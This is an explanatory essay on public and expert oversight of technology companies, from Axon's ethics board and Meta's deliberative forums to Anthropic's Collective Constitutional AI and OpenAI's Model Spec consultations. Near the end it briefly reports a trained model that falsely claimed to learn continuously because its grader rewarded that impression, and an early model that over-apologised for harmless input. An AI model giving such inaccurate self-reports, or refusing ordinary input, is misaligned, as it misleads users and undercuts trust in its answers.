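A few weeks later, gunmen attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it had begun formal development of a much more ambitious system, which would place Taser drones in schools and other public buildings, connect them to camera networks, and have a human operator fire them at attackers. Axon expected the full system to be ready in 2024. In the press release, which UAS Vision reproduces, Axon disclosed that most of the board had opposed the earlier police drone, and it invited the board to give further guidance. Friedman later said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed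 Drones* (2023).

Axon was entitled to reject the board's advice, but it had promised to ask for it, and the first operating principle applied from the time Axon was "considering" a risky technology. The board had never discussed drones in schools or the camera network, and it had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. It would therefore be a weak defence for Axon to argue that it had consulted the board about Taser drones for a year and was still two years from launching anything. But the members could do nothing to enforce the promise.

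Nine of the twelve resigned. One of them, the computer scientist Wael Abd-Almageed, told Reuters about the plan before the group published its statement. On Sunday 5 June, Smith announced that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback". The nine formally resigned on Monday in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

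Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who left had supported it. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser from Chicago, had voted to let the pilot go ahead but thought the plan for schools "fanciful". The members had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, but this time the company had skipped the consultation and adopted the kind of surveillance they had warned against.

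Smith found it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. But Friedman said the board never had a chance to explain its vote to Smith.

### Drones and face recognition return

Axon paused the drone project without giving up the idea. In early 2023 it told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea, not a product. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, and in September it told The Markup that it was still exploring a Taser drone in its research programme.

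By April 2025 Axon was offering Sky-Hero's indoor drones to US police so SWAT teams could look inside buildings before entering, according to DroneLife (2025). In 2026 an Axon executive told investors that demand for its drone products was accelerating, Barchart reported. There is no public record of Axon selling a Taser-armed drone, two years after it expected to have its system for schools ready.

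The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council replaced the board in September 2022. Its members are academics and community leaders, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and it advises on only "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup could find no public reports or operating principles from the council. Axon had also taken the old board's reports off its website.

Axon returned to face recognition on 2 December 2025, when it announced a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore cameras that could match faces against watch lists of 7,065 people, whom police had flagged as dangerous or wanted on serious warrants. Officers did not see the matches, which staff reviewed later at the station. Axon's chief executive called the trial research, not a product launch, in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*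 (Smith, 2025). He also revealed that Axon had continued laboratory work on the technology throughout the pause.

The board's 2019 advice provides a standard for judging the trial. The details on the right come mainly from Smith's post and a December 2025 Associated Press report.

| The board's conditions in 2019 | The Edmonton trial |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith says the technology is "significantly more accurate", but Axon did not disclose its evaluations |
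| Equal performance across races, genders and other groups | Axon concedes that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of benefits before development | Axon hopes the trial will show whether there are benefits |
| An open, democratic decision before a city adopts it | Police announced the trial on the day they sent their privacy assessment to the province's privacy commissioner |

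Smith reasonably argues that a pause based on poor accuracy should not last forever if accuracy improves. The board had left open whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be justified. But Axon decided by itself that it was time to test the technology on the public. Smith wrote that the company was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but did not explain what the council had advised.

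Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had needed her approval before starting the trial, which the police disputed (Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). A fault then stopped the face matching for a week, and the police asked for more time, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*, 2026).

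Battery life is also becoming less of an obstacle to face scanning on body cameras. In 2019 the board noted that a camera's battery could not support continuous scanning through an officer's shift. Axon (2026) announced a new camera in October with better battery life and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models.

### What the resignations achieved

The vote did not stop Axon, but the resignations seem to have. Axon knew about the 8–4 vote when it announced the drones, and mentioned it in the press release. Three days later it stopped, after learning that nine experts whom it had presented as independent advisers were about to denounce it. They were free to do so because Axon's announcement had lifted their duty of confidentiality. Members of the public had also protested on social media, and EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose employee Jennifer Lynch was one of the nine, thanked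 them. Nobody can separate the effect of these protests from that of the resignations, but the timing suggests that the resignations mattered.

Axon also lost little by pausing, because it had no Taser drone to sell and did not expect one for at least a year. A company already earning money from a product would have had much more reason to put up with a few days of bad publicity.

Axon could also manage without its advisers, and it set up a more compliant-looking council in only three months. By contrast, when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, they got Sam Altman back because the company could hardly have continued without them. Members of an ethics board might therefore do better to threaten to resign before a decision than to resign after it. Friedman and his colleagues pleaded with Smith before the announcement, but they have not said whether they warned him that most of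 them would leave.

Their departure did give other people arguments against the company. In January 2023 former members published a long report on the drone, with conditions such as accuracy thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before every use of force. The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder, cited the company's treatment of the board in a proposal to end the drone project. Axon opposed it, arguing that armed drones could replace many police shootings.

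Axon's ethics board could not restrain the company's competitors. EFF reports that one of them, Campus Guardian Angel, planned pilots in schools in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, with drones that can crash into an attacker or fire irritants. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was among the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because companies can set ethics aside when money is at stake. A law against armed drones in schools would have applied to both Axon and Campus Guardian Angel.

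By resigning, the members also gave up their access to Axon's plans. If they had stayed, though, their names would have lent credibility to a company they no longer trusted. Several people in civil liberties and racial justice groups told Friedman that he had been right to do the work and to resign. But when Axon brought back face recognition in 2025, he had to call for its test results through the Associated Press. The operating principles would have required Axon to tell the old board how the system worked, what data it was trained on and what the company had done about bias.

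## Citizen panels and user votes on company policy

While Axon asked specialists for advice, Facebook let all of its users vote on some changes to its terms of service and data policy from 2009 to 2012. It promised to obey the result if more than 30% of users took part. It then abolished the votes. Since 2022 the company, now called Meta, has consulted much smaller groups of ordinary people, whom polling firms select to resemble the wider population. Meta treats their recommendations as advice.

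### Facebook's three votes

In April 2009, Facebook adopted a rule that any policy change drawing more than 7,000 comments would go to a vote of all users, according to Reason (2012). Facebook held three votes.

| Vote | People who voted | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | 60 million | About 75% for the new terms | Adopted the new terms |
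| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87% for the old terms | Adopted the new terms |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | More than 300 million | 88% for the old terms | Adopted the new terms |

Only 0.32% of users took part in the first vote, but Facebook waived the turnout threshold and accepted the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that the company also planned to lower the threshold. Researchers had already dismissed the vote as "democracy theatre".

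In June 2012, most voters rejected Facebook's proposals, but this time Facebook applied the threshold, which was still 30%. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the company's statement that the result was only advisory and that it would adopt the changes anyway. Netimperative reported that a Facebook official conceded that voting was "a process that doesn't work".

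Facebook proposed its next changes on 21 November 2012 and opened the voting on 3 December, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*. By then it had more than a billion users, so a binding result required more than 300 million voters. Turnout was 0.067%, about 1/450 of what was needed. The threshold was a percentage of users, so the number of votes required had risen fivefold since 2009 as membership grew, while the number of people voting had hardly changed.

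Most of the proposed changes were technical, but one deleted the clause that gave users a vote (ABC News, *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook*, 2012). Of the people who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the old documents, which included the right to vote. Facebook adopted the new ones the day after voting closed, and from then on users could comment but not vote. Schrage (2012), Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy, wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the company had emailed users about the vote, publicised it in their news feeds, and clarified some of its proposals after reading users' comments and talking to regulators.

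Facebook had a fair reason for setting a turnout threshold, since without one, fewer than 600,000 people who happened to care about data policy would have decided for more than a billion. But it set the threshold so high that users had little reason to read two long documents and vote, and then used the low turnout to justify ending the votes. Facebook had also written the document that granted the voting right, and no separate rule, such as a supermajority requirement, protected that right from deletion.

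### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll replaces a mass vote with a sample of people who study a question before they answer it. Meta has run most of its "community forums" this way with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that an October 2023 forum on AI chatbots followed in the United States.

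1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,082 adults and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. Of these, 1,357 were interested.
2. The organisers invited 968 of them and kept the other 389 as a control group, who would answer the surveys without joining the discussions. In the end 393 people took part.
3. Participants received briefing materials that set out each proposal with arguments for and against it. An advisory committee had checked the materials.
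4. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups, usually of eight to ten. Software ran the meetings: it managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had said little and stepped in when someone was uncivil.
5. Each group wrote questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in front of everyone.
6. Participants took the survey again, and so did the control group.

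The control group helps researchers separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of other events in the same period. Suppose support for a proposal rises by 12 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group, perhaps because both groups read the same news. The researchers would attribute the remaining 8 points to the discussions.

Participation was voluntary, and across the four countries in the 2023 forum, fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed joined the discussions. YouGov adjusted the results for age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues consider them valid for each country's whole population. But those adjustments cannot fully correct for participants' interest in AI. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the forum attracted people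 who were keener on AI than the general population.

### Bullying in virtual worlds

Meta announced the forums in November 2022, after a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries. Its vice president for governance wrote that participants would make "non-binding recommendations" and that Meta would publish the results, respond to them and explain anything it decided to do (Harris, 2022, *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums*).

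The first large forum took place that December. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality spaces such as Meta's Horizon Worlds, where people meet as avatars. They considered 56 proposals, many of them about "members-only" spaces, which people join by mutual consent and where they may expect privacy.

Discussion made participants more willing to let platforms intervene. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Support for making the creators of spaces with repeated bullying take a course in moderation rose from 67% to 78%. Participants were less supportive of heavier penalties. Only 43% wanted platforms to remove such spaces, and 45% wanted to ban their creators from making more.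 The lab also says participants "declined to endorse" a ban on earning money from these spaces, although 54% supported it.

Meta credits the forum with one product change, writing in an overview of its forums that the forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer world creators a tool called mute assist. The tool detects swearing and other potentially offensive speech from strangers, and either mutes the speaker or shows the listener a quick way to mute them.

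The timing is consistent with that account. Stanford published the forum's results in June 2023, and Meta was testing mute assist by mid-October, according to Lokmat Times' *Meta's Horizon Worlds new feature lets you 'mute' people with foul language* (2023). At first the tool worked in only a few worlds. Meta later began extending it to public worlds and switched it on by default in those rated 10+ or 13+, though a world's creator can turn it off.

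The evidence that the forum led to the tool is Meta's own statement. Stanford's summary of the main results focuses on members-only spaces and does not mention muting. Participants also became more supportive of protection in public spaces, so they may well have encouraged Meta to build the tool, but Meta does not explain what it would have done without them. On its separate page about the forum, Meta names no product change and describes the exercise as a pilot "to establish proof of concept". Meta does not say on either page whether it adopted the moderation courses or the access to video, which large majorities had supported.

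### What people wanted from chatbots

The second large forum was about generative AI, which produces text and images. Meta wrote in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that the principles participants chose "could then help inform our systems". A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies, a publication about digital participation, that "the commitment is very real". Neither statement obliged Meta to adopt anything the participants chose.

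The forum took place over a weekend in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants in each country met separately and considered 38 proposals. The table gives the percentage in favour of five of them before and after the discussions.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use a person's past conversations even without telling them | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
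| Chatbots should use past conversations if the person knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Chatbots should prioritise standard answers that don't rely on personal data | 51 → 61 | 49 → 57 | 53 → 57 | 59 → 65 |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if users are told | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

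People became more comfortable with chatbots that remember users or seem human if users know about it, and less willing to accept either if they don't. Support for the limit on romance was strong from the start and changed little.

Broxmeyer (2024) announced the results for Meta in April 2024, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, and promised a similar forum in more countries. Meta gives its fullest explanation of how it used the results in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, a page last updated in March 2026. Meta says there that the results influenced its approach to chatbot memory, encouraged features such as notifications about the use of personal data, and helped a team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents.

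These claims are plausible but too general to check. The page does not name a product, give a date or describe a plan that Meta dropped because of the forum. It also reports the results selectively. Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations if users know about it, which fairly describes the figures. But the page omits that majorities in all four countries also wanted chatbots to prioritise standard answers that don't rely on personal data, and that at least 73% of participants in every country supported the limit on romance.

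Memory makes a chatbot more useful and gives people a reason to come back to it, so Meta had a commercial motive to develop it regardless of what the forum recommended. A limit on romance could drive away some of the company's most devoted users. If Meta had announced such a limit and credited the participants, that would have been much better evidence of their influence.

### AI agents and smart glasses

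In October 2024 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as making a booking. The 887 participants came from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can control this. They also favoured agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents adapted to their own culture over standardised ones.

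After this forum, Meta made more specific promises. It would publish more about how it used the results, and the lab would hold calls with people from every forum since 2022 to tell them how Meta had responded. Meta's later account, *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, summarises what participants thought and calls their views "helpful", but does not name anything the company changed.

Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum in November 2025, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were more open to risky uses if the agent needed the user's approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural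 norms rather than guess.

The companies said they wanted public feedback on questions they were already considering, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Neither the lab's account of the results nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* mentions an obligation to adopt a recommendation, or a product that changed because of one. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, welcomed the findings because they "underscore the importance of our key focus areas" of security, privacy and safeguards. By her account, the forum confirmed what Cohere was already doing. Stanford planned another forum for later in 2026, with more companies.

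Meta also held its own forum that month on wearable devices such as AI glasses, with 550 people from the same two countries. Americans generally wanted individuals to decide how people use these devices, while Indians slightly preferred the government to decide for public places. This difference matters because glasses that record affect people who never bought them. In its *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, Meta promises only that its product teams "receive briefings" on the findings.

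### Panels that companies did not convene

Universities, governments and nonprofits have also asked ordinary people about AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists a poll in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information. The lab also ran a deliberation on Colorado's AI law with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed what developers should be responsible for when their systems help make decisions about jobs, health care or housing. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, consulted people around the world about how much they trust AI agents. According to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, it designed that round with the organisers of the 2025 industry forum.

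None of these descriptions gives participants a right to make or block a developer's decision. A public panel has no contract with the company and no seat on its board, so its advice becomes binding only if someone with authority acts on it. The Colorado deliberation had the most direct route to binding force because its participants examined an actual law. If legislators chose to adopt the panel's conclusions, developers would have to obey them whether or not they had agreed to the exercise.

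### What a panel's advice is worth

Supporters argue that citizen panels give companies representative and informed advice. A well-chosen sample includes people who would never sit on a company's ethics board, and the 1,545 people in the 2023 forum probably resembled the public much more closely than the 668,872 who voted on Facebook's terms. Participants also valued the 2023 event, rating it at least 8 out of 10 in every country.

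The evidence that participants became well informed is mixed. In 2023 the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States, and by 7 in Brazil. But even after a weekend of discussion, fewer than half of participants in each country could pick an accurate description of how chatbots work, although the briefing materials contained the answer. People can decide whether a chatbot should tell them that it is saving their conversations without understanding the technology, but they would need to understand much more to judge whether a model's safety tests were good enough for release.

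Some answers also depended heavily on the wording. In Brazil, 78% of participants wanted chatbots limited to friendship, but 64% agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds". A company could use these results to justify either allowing or forbidding romantic chatbots.

Whoever writes the questions has a lot of influence. Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum, and its process for every forum begins with setting the agenda. Under its criteria, a suitable topic affects a whole area of policy, "not just a single product", which rules out asking a panel whether to launch a particular chatbot. All 12 topics in 2023 were about how chatbots should behave, and none was about whether Meta should release them or let children use them. Stanford's involvement and the advisory committee make it harder for a company to slant the arguments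 within a topic, but they don't add missing topics to the agenda.

Companies may also gain from the discussions themselves. In all four countries, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose afterward, by 9 points in Spain and by 4 or 5 points elsewhere. People often become less afraid of something once they know more about it, so the rise doesn't prove bias. But a company that sells AI benefits from it whether or not the company adopts any recommendations. In July 2026 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a symposium with industry on the "obstacles people face in adopting AI", according to its *Understanding AI Adoption*. The symposium also covered accountability and perceived risks, but its main question was one that a company selling AI would ask.

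The more serious objection is that companies can ignore the results. At the end of the forum on virtual worlds, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take their views seriously, but they answered before Meta had responded, so the figure shows only what they expected. A member of Axon's ethics board could at least resign and embarrass the company, but forum participants disband after a weekend, leaving no continuing body that could notice a broken promise or complain about it.

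A company could fix much of this without giving a panel the final say. It could let the university choose some of the questions before the event. It could also promise to respond by a fixed date to every proposal that won a majority in all the countries involved, and to explain each refusal. Meta already accepts a similar duty towards its Oversight Board.

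## Public input into the rules AI models are trained on

Meta's forums advised its staff on how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic used public input more directly by training a model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. OpenAI paid outside teams to develop ways of consulting the public, and in 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge possible chatbot answers. The participants influenced a research model at Anthropic and a rulebook at OpenAI, but each company still made the final decision on what its products learn.

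### How a constitution shapes a model

A model constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Their choices shape the model, but nobody has to write down the values behind them.

In Anthropic's alternative, Constitutional AI, a model does much of the judging, in two stages.

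1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it, as Nolan explains in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026). The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
2. A grader model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developer uses many such choices to build a scoring model, then trains the main model to give answers that score well.

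*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that this method is more transparent because the public can read and debate the principles. But reading the principles doesn't show how they affect the model. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

### Recruiting the participants

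Anthropic's employees wrote Claude's constitution in 2023, and the company acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to find out what a constitution from the public would look like. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of the experiment.

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not let the researchers balance the sample by race. After removing invalid entries, they had 1,002 participants.

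The researchers invited only people who had talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The filter probably tilted the sample towards people who already followed the subject, as happened with Meta's 2023 forum. The researchers assumed it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but reading about AI and discussing it takes much more interest than having heard of one product.

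The instructions to participants opened with "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and described the rules as ones "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". They also said participants would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. Many people could reasonably have concluded that they were writing rules for a product. Anthropic used the results to train a research model, but the instructions did not commit it to releasing that model or changing Claude.

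### Voting in Polis

Participants used Polis, an open-source website for large online discussions, which Taiwan's government has used to consult people on regulating Uber. Polis users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on, but they don't reply to one another. In this experiment, participants normally had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement.

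The researchers wrote 21 "seed" statements to start the discussion and show participants what a usable rule looked like. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and off-topic statements, which left 275.

They also removed demands that a constitution could not meet. One person wanted the AI to report illegal activity, and another wanted to keep people with criminal records from using it. The exclusions made sense for an experiment on training, but they meant participants could influence how the chatbot talked but not who could use it or what Anthropic did with it.

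Polis also sorts participants into opinion groups, using a method that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe in *Polis* (2021). The software records each vote as a number and fills in missing votes with the average for that statement. It then places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and divides them into two to five groups. In this case it found two groups, of 708 and 386 people, before the researchers removed invalid participants.

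### The formula for agreement across groups

If the researchers had simply counted votes, the larger group could have outvoted the smaller one. They used Polis's measure of "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated levels of agreement in each group. For a statement *s* and two groups, A and B:

Consensus(*s*) = P(A agrees) × P(B agrees)

Polis estimates each probability by adding 1 to the number of "agree" votes in the group and dividing the result by the group's total votes on the statement plus 2. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that these additions set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme result.

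Suppose 200 people in group A and 100 in group B vote on two statements.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Agreement overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should make jokes" | 196 of 200 | 65 of 100 | 87% | 197/202 × 66/102 = 0.63 |
| "The AI should explain its reasoning" | 172 of 200 | 86 of 100 | 86% | 173/202 × 87/102 = 0.73 |

The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so the statement about reasoning would have entered the constitution and the one about jokes would not, even though the latter had slightly more support overall. With two groups, a statement needs estimated support of at least 72.3% in each, and support that low in one group is enough only if the other is almost unanimous. If support is equal, each group needs about 85%.

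The formula gives each opinion group close to a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the formula does not protect a minority that Polis has not identified as a group. If a tenth of the people in each group oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes easily, even if the opponents are the people the rule affects most.

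Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, likewise criticise Polis for relying on a single division into groups. They propose comparing those who agree with each of the other statements to those who disagree, then averaging the results. Their measures were also much more robust to missing votes, which matters here because participants voted on at most 14% of the possible person-statement pairs.

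Blair and colleagues also show that the formula can score lopsided support higher than even support. If 70% of participants belong to one group and 30% to the other, a statement with 60% support overall scores 0.36 when support is 60% in both groups. It scores 0.43 when everyone in the smaller group supports it but only 43% of the larger group does. Anthropic's cut-off was high enough to exclude cases like these.

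### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas too. They did not base this cut-off on a theory of how much agreement a rule needs. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length and density because they did not know whether training would work otherwise.

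They then merged similar statements and reworded each one for the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post from October 2023, is unusually frank about how many decisions the researchers made themselves. The main ones were:

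- which public to ask, and how much participants had to know about AI
- which platform to use (they had built a prototype on a different one and dropped it at the last minute)
- what the seed statements said
- which of the public's statements to delete
- how much agreement a statement needed
- which statements meant the same thing, and how to reword them
- how much weight each principle received (they weighted all of them equally)
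- which prompts to train the model on, and how to test it.

Merging duplicate proposals was a difficult choice because it could hide how much support a rule had. If 20 people independently propose that an AI should tell the truth, that suggests they care about it a great deal, but after merging, their rule may count no more than one that a single person proposed. Anthropic conceded that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. Anthropic's own constitution, by comparison, is repetitive and uses the word "harmless" six times.

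The researchers considered it unlikely that 21 seeds among 275 statements had made a material difference, but the seeds may also have mattered more than they thought. At least nine of the 21 reappear in recognisable form in the public constitution, including five of the seven that the researchers had adapted from Anthropic's constitution. Participants strongly supported these nine statements, so the statements belong there, but their inclusion makes the public's views look closer to Anthropic's than they might have if participants had started without seeds.

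### How the two constitutions compare

About half the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's own overlap. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The public constitution has no close match for Anthropic's rules against giving the impression of medical authority and in favour of answers suitable for children.

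Participants mostly agreed with one another. The median statement had a consensus score of 0.70, and the researchers concluded that public participation might "transcend partisan divides". That conclusion is optimistic, because many of the statements were hard to oppose. The final list includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most worthwhile".

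The groups split on statements that forced a choice between values. The researchers had written two such statements as seeds, one saying that an AI should put the common good above individual rights and the other that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither reached the cut-off. A filter for consensus will always remove such questions, although developers need guidance on them most. The researchers also did not ask participants what the model should do when two accepted principles conflict.

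### What changed in the trained model

The researchers trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small Claude model of the time. They used the public constitution for one and Anthropic's for the other, and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
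| Helpfulness, as people rated it | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The last two rows use Elo, a rating system from chess. The 22-point gap is small and means that people would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the gap only just statistically significant, whereas the 2023 post reported no significant difference.

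The bias test consists of questions that a model cannot answer from the information given, such as which of two people, one young and one old, is bad with computers. A biased model chooses the answer that matches the stereotype. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, race and disability, though Anthropic describes the overall difference as small. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's principle on accessibility.

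The public's rules hardly changed the model's political leaning. The researchers compared both models' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans across the political spectrum, and both were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. The public's model resembled every political group less, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. The Americans sampled had asked for the model to be impartial, so their input apparently did not make it sound more like ordinary Americans.

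None of these tests measured whether either model followed its constitution, but the researchers' examples of individual answers offer some evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model answered no and explained why, while the other answered that it had no view. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, in keeping with a principle to choose the "least scary" response, while the other wrote the story.

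Another answer shows how a reasonable rule can have an unintended effect. Under the public constitution, the grader favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, it replied, "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously, even though the constitution also contains repeated instructions to be truthful. The other model correctly answered that it could not. Whoever proposed the rule probably wanted an AI that improved, but the grader could only reward answers that gave that impression.

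### What reached Claude

Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public's, but it has reported adding one principle from this research, which encourages respect for disability rights, according to its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024. Participants therefore affected a widely used product, but only through the one principle that Anthropic chose from their 75.

The test results give little reason for adopting so little of the public's constitution. Training on it reduced the model's bias with almost no loss of ability or helpfulness. But the researchers had tested it only on small models, and had needed close help from the inventors of Constitutional AI to train them. Early versions gave too much weight to harmlessness, and one responded to "hey" by apologising for its "inappropriate and harmful" previous responses. The researchers fixed this by adjusting the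 training, which participants could not have done by voting.

### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants

OpenAI began in May 2023 by announcing Democratic Inputs to AI, a grant programme that would pay other people to design a process for public input. It attracted nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams, and each received $100,000. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the teams built, including tools for video discussion and for letting the public audit models.

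Several teams looked for rules that political opponents could agree on. One of them, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for AI assistants on divisive subjects such as vaccines. Every guideline from its American sessions had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But each session also included a few people who thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers at all, and they strongly disliked the results of majority voting.

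The teams also found that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single consultation could soon be out of date. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, struggled to transcribe discussions because speech-recognition software worked poorly in major Filipino languages.

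The grants paid for prototypes and gave neither the teams nor their participants a say over OpenAI's models. In January 2024 the company said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for using public input to shape model behaviour.

### Public views and the Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, first published in 2024, which sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI said it was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August it published *Collective alignment* (2025), with the results of an exercise of the same size.

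About a third of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, and all could read English. OpenAI gave each person 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

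The 80% figure depends on how one AI model interpreted an often vague document, and does not mean that participants approved of 80% of the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which could have influenced its rankings. The breakdown by subject is more informative because concrete answers about sex and politics exposed disagreements that a rule such as "be fair" would have hidden. Anthropic's participants had mostly agreed about short, abstract rules.

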